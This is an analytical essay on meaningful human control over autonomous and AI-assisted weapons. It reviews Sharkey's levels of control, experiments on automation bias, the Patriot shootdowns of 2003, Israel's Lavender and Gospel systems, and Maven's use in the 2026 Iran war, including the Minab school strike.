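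Machines can also give people more time. In another summary in *Autonomous weapon systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin notes that constant video surveillance allows more time for decisions and puts "more eyes on target". He also expects robots to carry sensors that detect what people can't, such as radar that works through walls. And because a robot doesn't need to protect itself, it doesn't have to shoot before checking who the target is. Arkin is arguing for weapons that might one day make such decisions themselves, but all three advantages would help a human operator just as much. An operator who can safely watch the man with the rifle for twenty minutes, with a wide view of the field, has a good chance of seeing the wolf.

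Relief from routine work can help too. According to Saxon, flying the aircraft has become a secondary or even tertiary task for fighter pilots, because a digital flight computer handles steering and stability. This leaves pilots more attention for targets. But relief can go too far if it extends to judging whether an aircraft is hostile, because that judgment is part of choosing a target. The pilot of an F-16 has to combine readings from several sensors to judge whether an approaching aircraft is an enemy. The newer F-35 combines them itself and presents the result. A Dutch air force colonel told Saxon, "Whether it's correct or not, I don't know," and was glad not to have to spend time worrying about it.

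More time does not always improve deliberation. Saxon describes drone crews who watch a house for hours in case somebody comes out, and who can become bored and complacent enough to make mistakes that kill civilians. Software that monitored the house and alerted the crew when the door opened might keep them more attentive, provided it showed them the scene and not just its assessment.

Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, distinguish sensors that extend a person's own senses, as a night-vision camera does, from those that use algorithms to infer that an object exists and what it is. On the wolf, the first type gives the operator a wider or sharper view, while the second might put a box labelled "armed" around the man. They regard adding the first type as an important step towards supporting human judgement. A weapon could carry both, so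 much depends on the screen, which UNIDIR (2022), the UN's disarmament research institute, considers important for gaining and keeping situational awareness.

The same program can expand or restrict an operator's deliberation. Suppose an operator has 100 minutes to look at the 1,000 vehicles, or six seconds for each. If the software reduces them to 60, the operator can spend 100 seconds on each. But a commander who sees how fast the software is may allow only five minutes, which leaves five seconds per vehicle, less than without the software. The program is equally autonomous in both cases, and the difference is whether the commander lets the operator use the time it saves.

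### Has anyone had full awareness?

Sharkey's first condition demands *full* contextual and situational awareness, which few commanders can ever have had. Saxon cites Thucydides' observation that people in battle know little beyond what is happening immediately around them. The fighter pilots Saxon describes, who drop bombs on coordinates loaded by others, would fail the first condition and perhaps the third. *"New" Challenges for Future C2* (2025), a paper on army command, concludes that present procedures give commanders "acceptable, albeit not absolute" control.

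The fifth condition has a similar problem. A crew can't call back an artillery shell, but it can stop firing more. Artillery therefore meets the condition if the "attack" is the whole bombardment, but fails if each shell counts as an attack.

Taken literally, Sharkey's conditions would rule out a lot of ordinary warfare, which he presumably didn't intend. He calls level 1 an ideal but calls the conditions, which describe the same thing, necessary. The most workable reading is that "full" means enough to judge whether this particular target is lawful and what harm the attack would do. This reading is vaguer than Sharkey's wording but closer to the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

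Poor control in the past is also a weak argument for accepting poor control now. E-International Relations' *Artificial Intelligence, Weapons Systems and Human Control* describes how air-defence systems and other automated weapons have gradually made limited human control seem normal, without governments debating whether it should be. If existing practice set the standard, each new weapon could lower it a little more.

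Another possible reply to the objection is that commanders used to rely on other people's awareness. A general who can't see a valley can ask a sergeant who can, but with a weapon that searches by itself, there may be no such person to ask. The weapon's sensors may have recorded the wolf, but that doesn't help the man unless someone sees the recording in time. Suchman's *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (2016) discusses situational awareness as a requirement for action by humans, machines or combinations of the two. Sharkey requires it of the commander or operator, and the wolf example shows why, since information stored in the system doesn't help a person to doubt. This reply works less well for artillery and preloaded bombs, where there may also be no one to ask.

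### Does the psychology support the conclusion?

Sharkey says that more than a century of research supports the division between automatic and deliberative reasoning. But he relies heavily on one popular book, Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, for the four weaknesses. Psychologists still argue about whether there are two distinct processes or a range from faster to slower thinking.

In practice, slow reasoning can have the same faults as fast reasoning. For confirmation bias, Sharkey cites a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence about whether it deters crime. Both groups found fault with the study that contradicted them and ended up more convinced of their original view. They had time to read and to write comments, so deliberation did not remove the bias. An operator with half an hour might likewise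 spend it finding reasons to believe the software.

Fast reasoning can also be useful. Saxon notes that armies train soldiers to shoot, move and communicate without thinking, because hesitation can endanger them and those around them. But they also need to reason when the situation changes.

Arkin accepts much of the psychology but draws the opposite conclusion. People under stress distort or ignore information that contradicts their beliefs, so he proposes developing machines that don't. He describes simply being human as the weakest point in the process that leads to an attack. Sharkey replied at the same meeting that human failure at a task doesn't show that a machine would do better. It may only show that people were asked to work in a way that doesn't suit them. This is a good reply where changing the screen or the timetable would help, but it is less convincing when a missile is seconds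 away and no design could give the crew time to think.

Sharkey's case against levels 3 and 4 depends only on the claim that people check less when they are hurried, distracted or given a ready-made answer. Experiments can test this claim directly, and it is more modest than the claim that people have two distinct mental systems.

### One level for every weapon?

Sharkey applies the same verdicts to all weapons. This fits the early debate as the researcher Ingvild Bode recalls it in the European Research Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, with many people arguing for direct human supervision of each decision to use force and a ban on anything less.

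But a gun that shoots down incoming shells at sea poses very different risks from a drone searching a town for fighters. Sharkey allows for this difference in a footnote to his 2014 summary, though not in the five verdicts. He writes that fixed defences such as the Phalanx, which work in predictable places with little risk to civilians and under constant human supervision, "may be acceptable when used against military objects".

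Amoroso and Tamburrini, both members of ICRAC, turned this kind of exception into a general method by letting the required level vary with the circumstances. They also keep Sharkey's first three levels and change the other two slightly. Their level 4 drops the time limit, so it covers any weapon that attacks by itself while a supervisor can override it. Their level 5 adds that the weapon pursues goals people set when planning or activating it.

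They propose rules of the form "if the weapon has these properties, then it needs this level of control". The properties concern what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. Levels 1 and 2 are the default, and states may use a lower level only under exceptions that they have agreed internationally:

- Level 3 may be enough for targets that people chose during planning, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. It may also be enough in places without civilians, such as some deserts and parts of the high seas.
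- Level 4 may be enough for systems that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome.
- Level 5 is never enough.
- Loitering, learned decision-making and swarming make a weapon less predictable, so they count in favour of levels 1 and 2.

Under these rules, a South Korean sentry gun that needs a guard's approval could be acceptable, although it is at level 3, which Sharkey rejects. Amoroso and Tamburrini want the guard to check whether the figure on the screen is surrendering or wounded. To counter automation bias, they propose training and a design that gives the operator understandable information and the machine's reasons for its suggestion. They acknowledged in 2019 that most deep neural networks could not meet this design requirement. They considered weapons that fail it incompatible with meaningful human control, so their acceptance of level 3 is more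 limited than it first appears.

Their version handles the variety of weapons better, but it gives governments more to argue about, because they would have to agree on exceptions for specific types and models, and each would want its own weapons included. The places the rules describe may also change, as when fishing boats enter an empty stretch of sea or refugees cross a desert. An operator at level 3 would then have to notice that the exception no longer applied, which takes the awareness and time that Sharkey feared such an operator would lack.

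## Experiments on people who act on machine recommendations

If Sharkey is right about approval-only control, people who are free to refuse a machine's proposal will often accept it even when it is wrong. The approval rate alone can't show whether this happens, because an operator who approves 95 percent of a program's proposals may be careless, or the program may be right 95 percent of the time. To measure automation bias, researchers have to plant proposals they know are wrong and count how often people accept them.

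The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka did much of the early work in the 1990s. They described automated aids as a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use them as a shortcut instead of looking for information themselves. Cummings and Guerlain write in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool* that Mosier and Skitka found people relied on automated recommendations and paid less attention to information that contradicted them.

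Researchers now distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm. For example, a drone operator might attack a lorry that the software marked as a launcher, or fail to notice a launcher that the software left unmarked. Military experiments have mostly measured errors of commission, so they provide little evidence about how operators respond to vehicles that the software leaves unmarked.

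### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

In the most direct recent test, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the wings and tail. Each cadet judged ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, and the cadet could keep or change the first answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong. The comparison group was 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under who had done the same task in an earlier survey.

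The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which the picture showed enough to determine the answer. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer in an estimated 8.3 percent of cases, less than half the civilians' rate of 18.2 percent.

These rates probably overstate how well both groups did. The published counts match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that they include rounds in which the person had already given the same wrong answer as the AI and so could not switch to it. Among people who started with the right answer, the share who switched to the AI's wrong one was presumably higher.

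The same problem affects the study's other main result, that people rejected correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. The study counts any failure to switch after correct advice as "algorithm aversion", an unwarranted distrust of machines, and finds it in about 45 percent of rounds in both groups. But only about half of the advice was correct, so 45 percent of all rounds is nearly every round with correct advice. Many of these people must already have had the right answer.

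The difference between cadets and civilians is harder to dismiss, though its cause is unclear. The cadets got 77 percent of their practice answers right and the civilians got 52 percent, when guessing would give 50. The researchers adjusted for this gap in accuracy, but they tested the cadets in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and they acknowledge they can't prove that military training made the difference.

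The civilians came from a larger survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. To study how reliance on AI varies with what people know about it, the researchers combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it into one index. People at the bottom of the index had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent in the middle and fell to 16 percent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

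The hump is real but modest, and it doesn't measure automation bias directly, because a switch to the right answer counts the same as a switch to the wrong one. Respondents got an average of only 2.65 out of 5 practice aircraft right, so many were close to guessing and had little reason to keep their first answer. The 2026 study looked only at wrong advice and found no significant relation with AI background, but it tested for a steady rise or fall, so it could have missed a hump.

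### Approving a strike

Identifying an aircraft is only part of deciding whether to attack it. *Black Box Warfare*, a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026 (journal listing for *Black Box Warfare*, 2026), came closer to testing that decision. According to its abstract, reproduced in *AI for Military Support* (Schneier, 2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting program and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

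Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the program, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports no evidence of automation bias and complains that legal scholars have assumed this bias without testing for it. He warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

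The complaint is fair, and the study's sample is much larger than most and closer to the real users. But the reported results compare recommendations from a machine with recommendations from a human, not right recommendations with wrong ones. Suppose an officer approves 70 percent of the strikes that colleagues recommend and 60 percent of those that a program recommends. The officer is warier of the program, but the approved 60 percent could still include every one of the program's mistakes. The study is therefore good evidence that soldiers don't automatically prefer a machine's recommendation to a person's, but weaker evidence that they would catch the machine's errors.

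### When people can check for themselves

Two sets of experiments on shooting decisions had nearly opposite results, and the most likely explanation is what the participants could see.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and others put Australian trainee officers in the role of a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away. The trainees watched short films and clicked a mouse to shoot. In some films a stranger produced a rifle or a camera, and in others a gun or a phone. Some films had text labels like those of recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. In a first round with 54 participants, the labels had no significant effect on whether people made the right decision. The researchers suspected that the films were so clear that nobody needed the labels, so they blurred them and tested 27 more people.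 The labels still had no significant effect, although a sample of 27 could easily miss a moderate effect.

The participants ignored bad labels, which is reassuring, but they got no measurable help from good ones either, and they needed help. When the stranger wore military clothing and the label was wrong, the statistical model put the chance of a correct decision at 94 percent if the object was a rifle and 32 percent if it was a camera. About two thirds would therefore have shot someone holding a camera. (The researchers blame the camera's unusual shape.)

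In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), participants had no way to check a robot's advice. They saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. The robot gave its own view, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot introduced itself as fallible, but nobody told the participants that its advice was random.

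In the first experiment, the 135 participants reversed their identification in 58 percent of the cases in which the robot disagreed, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72 percent to 54 percent. In the second, 423 online participants reversed theirs in 67 percent of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65 percent to 41 percent, which is worse than chance. The robot's form made little difference. A machine that showed its verdict in a text box persuaded people almost as often as a talking humanoid did.

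People deferred to the robot mostly when they were unsure. In the first experiment, those who reversed their answer had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer. Someone who half remembers a symbol and believes the robot was built for the job has some reason to defer to it. The participants also had no way to learn that the robot was useless, because they never found out which answers were right.

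They had plenty of time, since the picture stayed on the screen for as long as they deliberated. But the symbol was gone, and thinking longer could not bring it back, just as it could not reveal the wolf outside the frame in Sharkey's example.

Participants were less likely to reverse a judgement that the target was civilian than one that it was an enemy, which is consistent with the Israeli study. Holbrook and colleagues interpret this as reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. If so, people may resist a machine more when it recommends attacking than when it recommends holding fire, which is safer for civilians than the reverse.

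### The Tomahawk experiment

Sharkey's main evidence against having a person approve a single machine proposal is Mary Cummings's experiment involving the Tomahawk cruise missile. The US Navy was designing a version that controllers could redirect in flight, and one strike could include as many as 128 missiles. If a new target appeared, a controller would have to choose which missile to send to it.

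Cummings and Guerlain tested 64 engineering students with two versions of a display printed on paper. Both showed a grid of missiles and targets, with the time left to redirect each missile to each target. One version also had circles showing the computer's ranking of the three possible missiles, from white for a poor fit to black for the best. Each student solved one problem with the circles and one without, while a fellow student timed them with a stopwatch. For half of the students, the briefing for the problem with circles included intelligence that the computer could not take into account, which made its top choice wrong.

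The circles made students significantly faster but did not significantly change their accuracy overall (p = 0.222). However, students given a wrong computer recommendation gave significantly fewer right answers than those given a right one (p = 0.024).

This experiment is weaker evidence than its frequent citation suggests. The students with the wrong recommendation also had an extra piece of intelligence to use, so their problem may have been harder regardless of the recommendation. A better comparison would be with students who were given the same intelligence but no recommendation. Cummings and Guerlain write that their test doesn't establish cause and effect, only that the aid seems to induce a bias. The students were also choosing a missile, whereas Sharkey is concerned with judging whether a target is lawful.

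The display also ranked three options, so the experiment resembles Sharkey's level 2 (choosing from a list) more than level 3 (approving one proposal). The results support his warning about ranked lists, but they don't show that one proposal is worse than several.

### Machine advice and human advice

People also follow bad advice from other people, so researchers can attribute an effect to the machine only if they compare it with a human adviser. The West Point cadets changed their answers about equally often for the AI and for the human analyst. In the nine-country survey, people switched most often for a human described as well tested, but when the adviser was described as still in training, they switched more often for the AI.

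*Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers whom people had come to know. For three months, 62 US cadets worked in a command simulation with an assistant, which was a humanoid robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. They then had to choose among five ways to divide the deaths in an invented war between soldiers and civilians. The assistant recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did ten of the 21 with a human. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect the civilians, and 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again.

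Moral dilemmas have no agreed correct answer, so the experiment measured influence rather than error. It also had no group that answered repeatedly without advice, and some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. Still, the nearly identical figures for robot and human advisers suggest that part of what people call automation bias is a general readiness to take advice. Replacing the program with a staff officer would not remove that readiness, but it would give the operator someone to question.

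### Whether people do better with the machine

An operator who sometimes accepts wrong advice may still make fewer mistakes than one who works alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed research on this across many fields. According to MIT Sloan, the business school where the three work, the review covered 370 results from 106 experiments that measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than either humans alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

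That standard is demanding. Suppose a person identifies 80 percent of vehicles correctly, a program 90 percent, and the person with the program 86 percent. The program has made the person more accurate, but the person has also changed some of the program's correct answers to wrong ones. This seems to have been the usual pattern. The Brighter Side of News' *Do humans and AI work better together or alone?*, a popular account of the review, reports that the teams generally beat people working alone but often did worse than the AI alone. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since, so it is probably even harder now for a person to add anything on tasks like recognising images.

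Combinations of humans and AI did better when the humans alone outperformed the AI alone. In targeting, if the operator's only job is to recheck whether a vehicle is a launcher, and the software is better at that, the operator's corrections may do more harm than good. The operator is more likely to contribute by judging something that the software doesn't, such as who lives beside the launcher or whether its crew is surrendering.

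Aids also help less than one might expect when the person is already doing well. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, software that pointed out possible targets did not improve performance at the times of day when people were most alert. Detection with the software did not get worse as people tired, which could matter on a long watch. But tired participants became more confident in their false alarms, the kind of error that can get the wrong people killed.

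Cummings and Guerlain describe a 2001 experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which pilots had to deal with ice forming on their aircraft. Pilots with a computer aid did better than those without it when its advice was accurate, but worse when its advice was wrong. The value of such an aid therefore depends on how often it is wrong and how bad the resulting mistakes are.

### Changing what the operator sees

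Sarter and Schroeder concluded that unless an aid is perfectly reliable, it should show the current situation without recommending an action. Cummings and Guerlain applied the same idea to their next Tomahawk design. The computer still worked out which missiles could reach the new target, because that was a laborious search by fixed rules, but it no longer ranked them. In the drone case, the software would find the vehicles and show where they are without marking any as the best target. This would keep much of the time savings, but the operator would have to choose a target without a recommendation.

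Explanations are another option. In *Black Box Warfare*, they removed the preference for human sources and, according to the abstract, led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the program's recommendations. But if an explanation only makes people approve more strikes, they may also accept more errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs get users to check the output independently, and that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

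A display could also tell operators how far to trust the program. The West Point cadets responded to this kind of information, changing their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told the adviser was well tested and 4.6 percent when told it was still in training. The researchers had made the advice right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the cadets were trusting a claim about testing that had nothing to do with the adviser's accuracy, though Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of well-judged trust. An accurate measure of uncertainty would probably help such operators, but an overconfident one would mislead them.

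Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or giving the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook and colleagues' own results are a reason for caution, because every participant had already committed to an answer before receiving the robot's, and most still abandoned it when the robot's answer was different.

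Requiring a written reason before approval is a popular proposal with little direct evidence to support it. In the study by Tossell and colleagues, cadets had to explain their choices after receiving advice, and about half still moved towards the advice. They could cite outcomes, duties or trust in their teammate. The experiment shows that people can find reasons to agree, but since everyone had to explain, it can't show whether more would have moved without that requirement.

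### From students to trained crews

Students and cadets are easy to recruit, but they are not the people who will approve attacks. One might hope that experience protects against automation bias, and the best evidence on this comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The figures from *Augmentation or erosion?* are these:

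| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. Lack of evidence explains much of the drone result, but it can't explain this one, because these were specialists doing their own job with the image in front of them. They did considerably worse than the careful operator in the drone example, who caught three quarters of the false flags.

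In aviation, similarly, CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. There is less evidence about senior officers. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, but the survey covered their trust in AI for strategic decisions, and the trust officers report may not predict how they use a system when they are tired.

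Simulations also leave out conditions that could push the results either way. Nobody dies if a participant is wrong, which may make people careless. Holbrook's task was not especially stressful, and no commander was waiting for the answer. Kahn and colleagues add that crews could be under a standing order to trust the software more than is warranted, and the fault would then lie with the organisation rather than the operator's psychology.

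The error rate may matter most. In several of these experiments about half of the advice was wrong, and no army would tolerate that for long in a fielded system. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has seen 200 correct proposals in a row may be less likely to catch a wrong one than a student who has seen ten proposals, some right and some wrong.

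These results support Sharkey's reason for rejecting level 3, since people who were entirely free to refuse wrong advice often took it, including some experts. But they don't support his distinction between approving one proposal and choosing from a list, because none of the experiments varied that while keeping the information and time the same. The Israeli study comes closest to approval-only control, and its participants were warier of the machine than of human officers.

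His 2014 exception for operators with enough time also remains untested, because no participant in these experiments had half an hour, a second camera and an analyst on the telephone. An army that wanted to rely on the exception could test it by inserting proposals it knows are wrong into a crew's exercises and counting how many the crew refuses.

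## Human approval of machine-proposed targets in war

Researchers running an experiment know which of the machine's proposals are wrong, but people fighting a war find out afterwards or never. The attacks by Patriot air-defence batteries on allied aircraft in Iraq are unusually well documented because they killed allied airmen and both British and American authorities investigated.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

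These attacks happened in March and April 2003, although Sharkey's guidelines date them to 2004. The British Ministry of Defence published a summary of its inquiry in May 2004, which may explain the error.

A Patriot's radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies each one by features such as speed, height and flight path. The crew can approve each launch or leave the system in automatic mode.

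Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force Tornado began its descent into Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Its flight path fitted a Patriot battery computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw a symbol for an incoming missile and sent an electronic query, but got no reply, probably because the Tornado's identification equipment had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

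The British inquiry found that the classification criteria were too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when Iraq probably had only a few kinds. The Army had trained its Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew could not easily ask anyone with a wider view of the sky. The inquiry also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew was free not to fire, but almost everything they knew about the object came from the system that had misclassified it.

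On 2 April another battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. In Scharre's reconstruction in *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready in case the missile was real. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. If this is right, the last human act before the launch was an order that nobody meant as permission to fire.

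The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in a January 2005 report. It described the system's operation as largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, which Iraq never made. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriots defended. With more than 4,000 friendly flights for every hostile missile, even a very low rate of misclassification would produce regular false alarms. The Patriots engaged all nine missiles, and the board judged nearly all of those engagements clear successes. It still recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

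### How the air-defence operator's job shrank

In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) argue that the Patriot crews' position resulted from decades of small changes. At least 89 armed forces use air-defence systems. Bode and Watts catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 such systems and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that the operator's role went from "active control to passive supervision" as designers handed more tasks to machines.

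The few tasks left to human operators were very hard. An operator who no longer tracks or classifies aircraft has to notice within seconds when a computer has tracked or classified one wrongly, and has had less practice at doing this work unaided. Bode and Watts call such control meaningless in two senses: the operator cannot deliberate at the system's speed, and people have come to accept less as human control over time.

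One case is Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian crew shot down near Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian investigators said the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it, so the airliner seemed to be coming from a different direction. An Iranian general said the operator had ten seconds to decide and couldn't reach his commanders. Canada, which lost many citizens and residents, has called Iran's account incomplete.

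The study explains well how a crew can end up with a veto it can hardly use. It doesn't show how often this happens, because Bode and Watts chose the four systems for their failures, and there is no comparable record of crews who looked at a false track and held fire. The historical argument is also easier to make for air defence than for other weapons, because fast missiles gave designers a strong reason to automate. That reason doesn't apply when the target is a building.

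### Gospel and Lavender in Gaza

Israel's military has used software to propose targets. Most of what the public knows about two of its programs, the Gospel and Lavender, comes from articles by the journalist Yuval Abraham in *+972 Magazine* and its Hebrew partner Local Call in November 2023 and April 2024. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, according to Abraham's sources, scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

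There is little doubt that machines increase the number of proposed targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a machine had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. He said the military attacked half of them. Officers may have rejected the other half, or they may have run out of time or aircraft.

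The claims about review are more serious and harder to check. Six Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023. They said officers had permission to treat its output almost as an order, without examining the raw intelligence behind it. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". At that rate, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or just over five 40-hour weeks.

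The sources put Lavender's error rate at about 10 percent, based on a manual check of several hundred names. The military reportedly approved wider use of the list after this check. At that rate, about 3,700 people on the whole list would have been marked wrongly. But the check's accuracy was limited by the intelligence the checkers used, and it measured errors in the list, not in the attacks. The number of names also depended on the threshold officers set, which sources said changed. One source said the people who trained the system used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the examples. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted such workers as correct matches.

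The time between approval and attack created another problem. Other software alerted officers when a marked man entered his family home, and the military often bombed the home at night. Several sources said that the military did not always check that the man was still there before bombing, and that he had sometimes left. Spending longer on the decision to approve him as a target would not have prevented this error.

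The Israeli military denied the central claims. It told *The Guardian* in April 2024 that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It said that the system in question was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently to verify that it met the definitions in international law and in the military's own directives.

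The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Cross-referencing sources to produce a score is one way of narrowing candidates, regardless of what the military calls the result. A directive can require an independent examination even when an officer with dozens of names to review spends 20 seconds on each. Abraham's sources describe what some analysts did, which can differ from the procedure described in the military's statement. These officers spoke anonymously about their own work, sometimes against their own interest, so their accounts are worth taking seriously, but they can't establish how common the practice was across the military or how long it lasted.

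If they are right, the approval was almost entirely nominal. An officer who checks only that the target is a man learns very little about whether he is a fighter.

### Maven before the Iran war

The American equivalent, Project Maven, began in 2017 as an effort to detect objects in drone video. Its successor, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to help staff identify potential targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on a recent book by Katrina Manson to describe an attack in which the early software played a definite part.

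One night in October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most surveillance aircraft were watching the compound, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the Americans had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The vehicle was carrying three men who, according to the survivor, were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Helicopter fire killed two of them and blew off the right arm of the third, Barakat. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

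As far as anyone knows, the software correctly detected a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the commander wrongly judged the people inside to be a threat. No public source establishes what the commander saw or how long the decision took. Still, the software started the sequence, and without it the Americans might never have noticed the three men.

Shabibi also examines Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, and finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The title goes further and says that the introduction of AI "saw increased civilian harm", which claims only that the two coincided. The Trump administration had loosened the rules for attacks in parts of Somalia earlier in 2017, which could have increased the harm with or without Maven. The US military keeps secret how many of its strikes the software aided, so outsiders cannot separate Maven's effect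 from that of the looser rules.

### Maven in the 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, and that the number reached 13,000 within a month. On 11 March, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing five people familiar with the matter, reported that the Israeli military was also using Maven. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary, says Maven was used in almost all of 13,500 US strikes.

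A thousand targets a day averages one every 86 seconds, but reviewing each target can take longer than that because many people work on targets at once, and staff prepare many fixed targets months or years before a war. There is little evidence on actual review times. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have only "exceedingly small" windows to check the intelligence and make sure that targets are legitimate, but he gave no figure.

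"Supported by Maven" is also vague. It could mean that software found the target, or that staff used the system to store an old target, match a weapon to it and track the result. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said in March that AI tools helped leaders to "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions faster". He did not specify which decisions. The difference between finding a target and processing an existing one is important for the war's best-known mistake.

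### The school at Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in the southern city of Minab during lessons. According to Just Security's account, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room after the first impact and called parents to collect them. The second missile hit that room, and a third probably landed close by. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media, cited by KEYT, counted 168 children and 14 adults.

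The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. According to Air Force Times, Amnesty International analysed satellite images and found that the building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website, but data from the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command reportedly used that data to draw up the coordinates without checking it against current images.

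More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon on 12 March whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon has not answered publicly. The day before, The New York Times (2026) had quoted officials who thought the error was unlikely to have come from new technology and was probably an ordinary human one. According to the article, Anthropic's Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets.

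In July, The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a CNN report based on three sources. They said the platform staff use to develop targets contained alerts that the intelligence was years out of date and needed rechecking. According to the sources, senior officials ignored the alerts for "expediency", and this contributed directly to the strike.

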